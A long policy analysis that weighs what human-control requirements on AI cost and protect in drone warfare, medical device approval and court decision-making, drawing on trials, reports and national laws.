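CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Nearly all of these drones depend on a continuous link to an operator. Jamming, hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all break that link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Autonomous software on the drone can finish the attack without the link.

Software can guide a drone to a target in two ways, which raise different legal and moral questions. With terminal guidance, an operator picks out a particular vehicle on the screen and the software steers the drone towards it for the last stretch, even if the picture is lost. Under Directive 3000.09 such a drone is only semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. The operator could also send the drone to an area with instructions to attack any tank of a certain model. That would make it an autonomous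 weapon, because under the directive, choosing a model of tank or aircraft is not specific enough to count as choosing the target. The Ukrainian drones that identified Russian bombers in June 2025 could be either semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether a person chose each aircraft.

The most cited evidence on terminal guidance comes from Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025). She reports that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to around 70% or 80%, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. If the attempts are independent, a unit needs 15 drones to have a 90% chance of at least one hit when each drone has a 15% chance of hitting, but only two when each has a 75% chance.

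These rates do not come from a controlled trial. Success depends on the pilot's skill, the strength of the jamming and the kind of target, and units may use the better drones in different conditions from the ordinary ones. Developers also benefit from reporting high figures. A drone that hits a parked truck 75% of the time may hit a moving vehicle under a net much less often. Even if the true improvement were half as large, it would still be a strong reason to use terminal guidance.

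An army that forbids its drones to choose targets can keep most of this gain. It loses the gain only if it also requires an operator to stay in contact with the drone until impact. That second rule adds protection that choosing the target beforehand cannot, because the operator can call off the attack in the last few seconds if, for example, a civilian appears. How much the army loses under this rule also depends on what else can defeat jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect and which keep the pilot in control. The cable adds weight and limits range, but where it is long enough, an army can keep full human control and still hit its targets.

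Requiring a human to choose the target is a greater military disadvantage when a drone is beyond the reach of any communications link. If a drone flies 100 kilometres towards a convoy and the convoy has moved, it can attack the old position, return, or look for a new target by itself, and only the last of these is likely to be useful. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts the ability to operate without a constant link among the main military attractions of autonomy in the opinion article *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. He also thinks the technology alone is unlikely to be able to tell civilians from soldiers. Both points apply fully to a drone that searches for targets far behind the front, since nobody can correct it there.

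It is unclear how far Russia has moved toward full autonomy. *Defining Autonomy* states that no country has fielded a drone able to carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia has come closest. Later it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. The first statement is more careful. If it is right, Russia's lead in learning from use, which worries many American planners, is smaller than the second suggests. CSIS still makes a fair point that a country cannot match a rival's experience by deliberating, and it recommends that American forces gain their own in exercises. A state that restricts autonomous weapons could do the same, since its forces can learn a good deal about navigation and jamming from exercises without putting civilians at risk, though they would learn less about how a determined enemy will try to deceive the software.

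### The number of operators

It takes three to six people to hit one target with a small first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. CSIS lists a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander to decide whether to attack. An army short of soldiers would like to use fewer people for each strike and keep them away from the front.

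Autonomy could replace much of the piloting, but the human-decision requirement applies to the commander's approval of attacks. Suppose a flight takes 20 minutes and a careful look at the target takes one. In those 20 minutes, a pilot can fly one drone, while an officer who only approves attacks could review 20 targets. If software did all the flying, human approval would take a twentieth of the labour that piloting takes now. The requirement would start to delay attacks when many drones found targets in the same minute, which may happen in a large attack but not on an ordinary day. Requiring one pilot per drone would prevent nearly all of the labour saving.

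Larger headquarters show a similar pattern. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that gathers sensor data and helps staff find targets and match them to weapons. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to what a cell of some 2,000 did in the Iraq war of 2003. The comparison is rough, because it sets exercises against a real war and 20 years of progress in computers and communications separate the two. Even so, it shows that most of the 2,000 were collecting, sorting and passing on information, all of which an army can automate while people still approve each strike.

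This saving creates a new problem, because the people who remain see the battle through the software's suggestions. The present directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous when software finds, ranks and proposes targets and a person picks from the list. CSIS argues that software which assigns targets to drones will soon pick and attack those targets in the directive's sense, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should therefore include it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the existing framework and warns that people often confuse its categories. A wider definition would bring more software under review, but it would not settle how much attention an officer must give to each suggestion, which matters more for the people listed as targets.

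### What errors cost the side that deploys

The Patriot air-defence system was an early example of how automation can harm the side that uses it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with good results, but also shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the system's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

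Requiring a human decision would not have saved the Tornado, because people did decide to fire. They had little time and no good independent information, so they accepted the computer's label. Human approval prevents errors only if the person can get information that the machine lacks. In the Patriot's case, a better link to other radars might have helped more than another approval step. The incidents also show that a force's own autonomous weapons can harm it even when the enemy does nothing clever, as in the bad first year of the waiting example.

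In Gaza the reported errors harmed civilians. *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the error rate.

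If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Checking all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The longer checks would occupy 26 officers on eight-hour shifts for a month. That is a trivial number of officers for an army fighting a major war, so a shortage of staff can hardly explain the 20-second checks. More careful checks might have reduced the number of strikes, though, because officers would have rejected more names.

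American weapons under development show some of the same risks at an earlier stage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent more than 300, some were at an early stage, and a careful team should find risks. The answers on monitoring are harder to excuse, because a force that does not monitor its systems after deployment will not learn from their failures and so loses much of the benefit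 of deploying them first. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Required testing also takes time, and it mostly protects the force that does it. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic trials against an adversary who adapts, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a system that does something unintended. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut proposed funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, Liang reports. A force that saves time by testing less may find faults in battle, when the enemy can exploit them.

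### Escalation at machine speed

Autonomous weapons may also start or widen a fight that neither government wants. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a war game set in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Players decided how much authority to give their machines, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because risking soldiers' lives shows much more clearly than risking drones that a government cares about the outcome.

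One game cannot show how probable such an escalation is. The players used imagined weapons and faced no real losses, and another group might have been more cautious. Still, the game shows how a small clash can grow before a leader has heard about it, even when each side's systems respond correctly to the other's. Unlike a slower drone strike, such an escalation harms both sides. Two rivals who both fear it are in a situation closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma, at least for weapons that fire back automatically across a border.

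Requiring a human decision has little military downside here, too. Local air defence must react in seconds, but a strike on the base the attack came from can usually wait for a person. An army can therefore automate its air defence and still require human approval for return strikes. Waiting for approval may let launchers fire again before they are destroyed, but it gives the army time to find out whether the first shot was an accident.

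### How fear of rivals changes public support

Public opposition to autonomous weapons might restrain democratic governments even when their generals want to move faster. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how firm that opposition is. Earlier pollsters had asked Americans, without giving any context, whether they approved of such weapons. In two survey experiments, Horowitz varied the situation that respondents read about. Support for developing the weapons was significantly higher when other countries or armed groups were developing them, and respondents were much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops.

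Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later ran an experiment with a large American sample, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024). Attitudes to autonomous weapons depended strongly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than those under human control. This supports Horowitz's general finding that opposition depends on context, but the experiment did not retest the effect of rivals having such weapons. Both studies asked Americans about hypothetical cases, so neither can show how voters would react to a real programme or to photographs of a mistaken strike.

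The effect matters because beliefs about rivals are easy to change and hard to check. Semafor reports that a British defence official, explaining why his ministry might drop its requirement that people choose targets, said "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". If the public responds to the same argument, a claim that Russia has fully autonomous drones can weaken support for restraint even if the claim is false.

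### Which limits are expensive

The evidence on performance is thin, and much of it comes from people with an interest in the result. It is still good enough for a rough ranking of the main limits, because the differences between them are large.

| Limit | Where it binds | Likely cost in battle |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each defensive shot | Fast missiles, large salvos | Very high |
| An operator stays in control until impact | Heavy jamming | High where a cable will not reach |
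| A person chooses each target, software may finish the attack | Beyond radio contact | Low near the front, higher far behind it |
| An officer approves each planned strike | Very long target lists | Low |
| Tests and senior approval before fielding | Weapons that change every few weeks | Some delay, fewer losses to the force's own errors |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Almost nowhere | Close to none |

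The limit in the third row matters most for policy because it is roughly what people mean when they ask for human control over killing. Armed forces lose little by accepting it today because terminal guidance preserves most of the benefit of autonomy. They could lose more if jamming spreads further behind the front, or if software becomes much better at telling a tank from a tractor. A state that adopts this limit should expect growing pressure to loosen it.

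Armed forces also lose little by accepting the nuclear limit, but for a different reason. A state with submarines or mobile missiles that can survive a first strike does not need to respond within seconds, so a machine's speed gives it almost no advantage, while an error could be fatal to both sides.

CSIS attributes the American lag behind Ukraine in drone warfare to the way the United States organises its forces, and none of these limits explains most of it. Each service builds its own command software, and much of the effort goes into connecting old systems to one another. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as units asked for new functions. The US Army secretary told senators that Delta links every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. The Pentagon has responded with a new Autonomous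 Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 and that it should reach its first operational stage by October 2027. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts this kind of difficulty, since the United States has the money but reorganising its forces is harder. Letting drones choose their own targets would do little to fix that, because it would not connect an army drone to a navy missile.

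## What slower approval of medical AI costs and prevents

Most restrictions on medical AI require approval before use, and some states also reserve diagnoses or prescriptions for doctors. Medicine is a good area in which to test whether delay does more good than harm, because fear of rival states has little influence on decisions there.

### Three ways to approve the same software

Some software reads mammograms, the breast X-rays that doctors use to look for cancer in women without symptoms. It marks suspicious areas and gives each examination a risk score.

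In the European Union, the maker first determines the software's risk class under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs a diagnosis usually falls into a middle class, or into the top one if a mistake could kill. The maker then submits its clinical evidence to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check devices. Once the maker has a certificate, it can sell the software throughout the Union. The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems will also apply from August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

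Manufacturers would prefer a single set of rules to the current two, the EU's AI Act and its medical device law. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, blames the Council, where national governments vote, for keeping both. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a change that, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, would by default exempt devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements and the double assessment they bring. Device law would still apply, and the law firm Hogan Lovells does not regard the proposal as deregulation.

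In the United States, a company that makes software for reading mammograms normally asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear it as "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale. This is quicker than running a new trial, but after a long chain of such comparisons, a new device can differ greatly from any that a trial has tested. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on the monitoring of high-risk devices, notes that an Institute of Medicine report recommended abolishing this route because it could not assure safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, but even then only a minority of makers have to run randomised, blinded trials.

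Some medical software needs no clearance in the United States. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a clinician's decision does not count as a device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists. The first condition excludes any software that analyses medical images, so the mammogram reader still counts as a device. A program that suggests a follow-up from the radiologist's written report might be exempt if the doctor can check the reasons for the suggestion.

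In January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency will now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, since most of the earlier policy remains. Both can be right, because a modest change in wording may free many products that had come close to meeting the conditions. Software that reads medical images had never come close.

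China's device regulator generally requires clinical validation data, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025). Developers must report measures such as sensitivity, the share of cancers the software finds, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Systems that directly influence treatment typically fall into Class III, the most strictly regulated class. China also limits what doctors may do with an approved tool. A national rule of February 2022 prohibits AI-generated prescriptions in online care (Mok, *Implementing Rules for Overseeing Online Diagnosis and Treatment*, 2022), and Hunan province announced the same ban in February 2025. Chinese doctors may still use AI to read images and help plan treatment, according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025). The government promotes such uses, and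 a November 2024 guide lists 84 across health care, according to Chambers.

The AI mammogram reader can therefore reach patients in all three places, usually with a radiologist signing the result. The three differ more on prescribing, where one American state now permits something close to what China forbids.

### Utah and Illinois

Utah lets an AI agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. As safeguards, physicians review the software's output for the first 250 patients, and the system passes some cases on to people, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state is tracking safety, medication adherence, costs and patient satisfaction, and the Utah Department of Commerce promises in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for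 AI Prescription Medication Renewals* to publish the findings.

A review of 250 patients can catch common faults but not rare ones. If the physicians find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of cases). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors. Tracking after the first 250 patients therefore matters more for safety than the review.

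A renewal is less risky than a first prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But the patient's kidneys may have failed since then, and the software may have no record of it. In May 2026 Utah considered making access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of those records against the information American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That is a fairer standard than a doctor with a complete file and plenty of time, because a patient whose prescription lapses is also in danger.

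Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act prohibits anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supporting work, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) from the state's licensing department, IDFPR. *Illinois follows Nevada, prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* reports that fines run up to $10,000 for each use and that Nevada had passed a similar ban earlier.

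Utah and Illinois may both have chosen sensibly, because the uses differ. An auditor can check a prescription renewal against a guideline, but a harmful conversation is much harder to detect, and the person harmed may never come back. Illinois will learn a lot about prescriptions from Utah's results but almost nothing about therapy. If every state bans AI therapy, none will find out whether it could help people who cannot get a therapist. The ban may also miss much of what people do, since anyone in Illinois can confide in a general chatbot not sold as therapy.

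### Why another country's lead does little harm

If Swedish radiologists find more cancers with AI, no Norwegian woman is worse off, and Norway can read the published results. Rivalry (k) is therefore close to zero here. A long wait mostly harms the state's own patients, who go without a tool that already works elsewhere.

A country that waits can also lose firms and data. Makers tend to test a product where they can sell it, so they tune it to that country's patients, scanners and record systems. The software may then perform worse in the hospitals of a country that adopts it later. In the waiting model, this means s is below 1 even though the product and the research are for sale.

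Dependence on imported systems could bring rivalry back. A foreign supplier can raise its price or withdraw its service, and its government may be unfriendly. This matters less if a hospital can easily switch suppliers. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, designed its decision-support tool so that the American model behind it is easy to replace (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Slow approval is also only one cause of dependence. A country with lax rules but no AI industry will still import its systems, and will do so sooner.

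### What patients have gained so far

The strongest evidence on image reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women were randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and detected 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

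Extra detections do not prove that women benefit, because screening also finds tumours that would never have made anyone ill. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit for calling AI no worse than two readers. The fall could easily be chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. Sensitivity did improve, from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity stayed at 98.5%.

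For a country that screens a million women a year, the best estimate is about 210 fewer interval cancers for each year of AI use, with a range from 620 fewer to 320 more. The saving in labour is more certain. With two readings per woman, a 44% reduction saves 880,000 of two million readings. If a radiologist reads 50 an hour, that is 17,600 hours, or the work of ten or eleven full-time specialists. The saving is much smaller where one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States. A ministry that waited for the final results, which came three years after the last woman joined, gave up a useful but modest benefit.

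The Penda clinics tested a different kind of tool. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, while the clinician makes every decision. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. When the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

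A later randomised trial in the same network, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health more carefully. It enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, and reviewers found no sign that it had harmed anyone. Treating the earlier fall in errors as a measure of better health would probably have overstated the harm from slower approval.

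The trial also shows where some of the benefit may be lost. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified 72% of the time. A requirement that humans make the decision allows this kind of loss. But without one, patients would be exposed to the 4% of alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and nobody has tested what would happen under those conditions.

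### When doctors lose practice

Early adoption may weaken the skills that a country's doctors would need if it later restricted medical AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, which had introduced AI to highlight polyps in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the tool was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

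The Polish study compared two periods and was not randomised. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the season, a trend over time or a change in patients could explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not change. In Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of procedures before they had AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. The two studies counted different growths, and the Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without. Loss of skill is a real possibility, but the evidence for it in colonoscopy is now mixed.

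Even the Polish figures do not show that waiting is better. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that gains 8.1 points when it uses AI and loses 6 when it doesn't would have a higher overall detection rate if it used AI in more than about 43% of its colonoscopies. The lost skill would matter most if the system failed or the government withdrew it.

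### The drug lag and thalidomide

Thalidomide is the classic case of a delay that prevented harm. A West German company sold it as a sedative from 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 children. The FDA received an application to sell the drug in the United States in September 1960. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data and had not approved the drug when the German company withdrew it 14 months later, in November 1961. The delay kept the number of US cases small, and most of those came from samples or from tablets bought abroad.

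Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster in 1962 by requiring makers to prove that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. Many medicines then reached Americans years after they reached Europeans. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell documented this "drug lag" in the early 1970s by comparing the United States with Britain, and the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. People who died because a medicine had not yet been approved were much harder to identify than children with malformed limbs, which made delay look less harmful than it was.

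Thalidomide cannot justify the whole lag, because Kelsey held it back under the older law, which required proof only of safety. Requiring proof of effectiveness mainly protected patients from drugs that did nothing, a real benefit but hard to count. Britain's earlier use of new drugs also harmed some patients. From 1970, British doctors prescribed practolol, a heart drug the FDA never approved. It damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen before its maker withdrew it from general use.

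Part of the lag at the FDA also came from a shortage of reviewers rather than the demand for evidence. After Congress allowed the agency to charge companies fees in 1992, it hired more reviewers and worked faster while keeping its standard of proof. Waiting in a queue for review does not protect patients. The difference between delays caused by understaffing and delays caused by gathering evidence also matters for medical AI in Europe, where Morgan Lewis reports that notified bodies doubt they have the staff to meet proposed deadlines.

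### Devices that Europe approved first

With medical devices, the United States was again more restrictive than Europe. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) found in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* that new heart devices reached the European market three to seven years before the American one. Only seven of the 27 devices they examined also had American approval.

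Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) tested whether faster approval led to more safety problems in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They followed 309 new cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% (62 of 232) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% (11 of 77) of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for device type, company size and other factors, the risk of an alert or recall was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe (confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

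That supports waiting, with some reservations. The 232 devices include 103 that the United States had not approved. American review may have kept weak products out, or the makers of these devices may never have applied. Hwang and colleagues counted alerts and recalls rather than injured patients, and did not count the people who were helped by getting a device early. Still, the study was much better than the earlier evidence. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 systematic review, found only one direct comparison of European and American recalls, a consultancy's report that the device industry had paid for.

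With these devices, the restricting state produced much of the evidence, because its rules forced makers to run trials. This reverses the waiting model, in which the deploying state learns and the late adopter copies. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a researcher on the study says that European clinicians seemed to be waiting for American results before recommending a device. States learn little from using a device if nobody collects and publishes the results, and makers had published the main trial for only 49% of the devices that Hwang and colleagues classed as major innovations.

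### Software that changes after approval

AI differs from drugs and implants in ways that support both faster and slower approval. A hospital can restore last month's version of a mammogram reader within hours, whereas a patient with a faulty hip implant needs surgery to remove it. This makes early mistakes with AI less harmful, provided that somebody notices them. But interval cancers can take two years to appear, so a version that misses more tumours could harm many women before anyone thinks of switching it off. Every thalidomide tablet had the same ingredient, but AI software can change after approval, and a single update can introduce the same fault in every hospital that uses it. No single surgeon could make a mistake on that scale.

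Frequent updates weaken the case for a long review of each version. The Penda clinics tested their tool with GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released much more capable models, so the trial may understate what a clinic could gain today. If approval took a year and a maker released a new version every three months, patients would always use software four releases old. Regulators can reduce this problem by approving in advance a maker's plan for what it may change, how it will test each change and which results would stop a release. The FDA already accepts such plans, and the AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider specifies at the first assessment.

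The drug lag is therefore a poor guide to how long a regulator should hold back each update, though it is still a reason to worry about queues. The device comparison is more relevant, because it concerns whether makers have to produce evidence at all. For AI that reads mammograms, a regulator could allow the first version in a limited number of hospitals, require them to report interval cancers, and have radiologists read some images without AI. Those readings would keep the radiologists in practice and give the regulator a baseline for judging the next version.

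## What keeping decisions with human judges costs and protects

Almost every state that uses AI in its courts still requires a judge to make the final decision. States differ in how much they let software do before that. It might just transcribe the hearing, or it might summarise the evidence, select precedents and write a judgment for the judge to sign. A country could therefore keep this requirement and still change most of how its courts reach decisions.

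### How far the software may go

The EU AI Act, as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, classifies an AI system for courts as high-risk if it helps a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Judges may use such a system if it meets the Act's requirements. Recital 61, in the preamble, adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", although a recital guides interpretation and is not binding by itself. Systems used in the same way in arbitration and mediation are also high-risk when the outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

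A system is exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. In the European Commission's examples, software that extracts facts from repetitive claims and groups similar ones may be exempt. If the software also searches for past decisions and suggests text for the new one, the whole system is high-risk, even if each part might have been exempt on its own. Transcribing hearings and assigning cases by workload fall outside the category altogether. Courts and suppliers have had little time to get used to these boundaries, because the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still out for consultation in May.

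The Act also bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The police may still use software to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale) reserves for magistrates every decision on the meaning and application of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the measures a court adopts. Riva Crugnola (2026) calls this a "reservation of humanity" and thinks one could already derive it from the AI Act. A less well-known paragraph may restrict courts more, because it requires the justice ministry to authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act applies in full. The EU's postponement of the Act's high-risk duties probably prolongs this requirement. Italian legal practice already includes varied uses of AI. The Oxford Institute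 of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Italy* lists chatbots and tools that map case law, and Maglione, in *Technology and the future*, describes judicial offices and law firms using AI to analyse files and draft documents.

France has an unusual law, in force since 2019, that makes it a crime to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The amendment that proposed the ban in the Assemblée nationale took its penalties from the criminal code's data-protection offences, which carry up to five years in prison. In reply to the deputy Mis's question, *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique*, the justice ministry named a 1978 law as the main guarantee against fully algorithmic justice. That law bars courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate their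 personality. The ministry also described a 2017 trial of predictive software in the appeal courts of Douai and Rennes, where judges and lawyers agreed that the product did not meet their needs.

Brazil gives its judges more freedom to draft with AI than the EU does. The National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) classes help with drafting judgments as low-risk, even on the substance of a case, if the judge gives the instructions and finalises the text. The EU treats such drafting as high-risk. If a Brazilian court offers no suitable tool, its judges may, after training, subscribe privately to a commercial chatbot, but they may not use it for secret documents or high-risk tasks. Judges can choose whether to mention the AI in the judgment, although the court's internal system must record its use. The resolution does ban court software that people cannot review or correct,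 and software that predicts crime or reoffending from personal traits to justify a judicial decision. The EU's ban on crime prediction applies only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personal traits, a limit that Brazil's ban does not have.

China has the firmest wording against AI replacing judges and also promotes AI in courts most actively. In *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Supreme People's Court says AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and lets users decline AI help. It also tells courts to support AI that reviews evidence, drafts legal documents and warns when a ruling deviates from the usual standard. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* records that courts, prosecutors and police use AI nationwide, but that China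 has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings and no compulsory training.

| | Final decision | AI drafts of judgments | Another notable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Human, according to the preamble | Allowed as a high-risk use | No crime prediction from profiling alone |
| Italy | Judge, by statute | Ministry must authorise court use for now | EU rules also apply |
| France | Judge | EU rules apply | No profiling of individual judges |
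| Brazil | Judge | Low-risk if the judge directs and finalises them | No prediction of reoffending from personal traits |
| China | Judge | Encouraged | Software warns of unusual rulings |

Estonia does not belong in the table as an exception, although many articles still cite its "robot judge". In March 2019 Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked officials to design an AI that would decide small claims of up to €7,000. The ministry said in 2022 that it had never had such a project or ambition. It was looking at automating procedural steps, including in the handling of payment orders, which courts issue when a debtor does not contest a debt. Politicians are therefore wrong to cite Estonia as a rival that already runs AI courts.

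### What a backlog costs

Rivalry (k) is close to zero in the courts, as in medicine, so the harm from restraint falls on the country's own litigants. A company that cannot collect a debt may go bankrupt before the hearing, and a defendant held in custody loses months even if the court acquits him.

Brazil shows why a government might accept AI drafting. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) reports that the country has a backlog of 80 million cases and that the average judge issues nine decisions per working day. The Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) reports that more than 15 million new cases arrived in the first half of 2025, and attributes the spread of AI in the courts to this overload.

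A judge who makes nine decisions in an eight-hour day has about 53 minutes for each, including hearings. If an AI drafting tool saved ten of those minutes, the judge could make about 11 decisions a day, or 23% more. If the courts now just keep up with some 30 million new cases a year, and each decision closes one case, the extra decisions would reduce the backlog of 80 million cases by about seven million a year and clear it in 11 or 12 years. A country that banned the tool would still have a backlog of 80 million then.

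That estimate leaves out how people respond to faster courts. Lawyers can use AI too, and if it made lawsuits cheap enough that they filed a quarter more, the backlog would grow even with faster judges. Courts might then need AI just to keep up. The estimate also assumes that the judge spends the ten minutes on another case, but it might be better to spend them on the same one.

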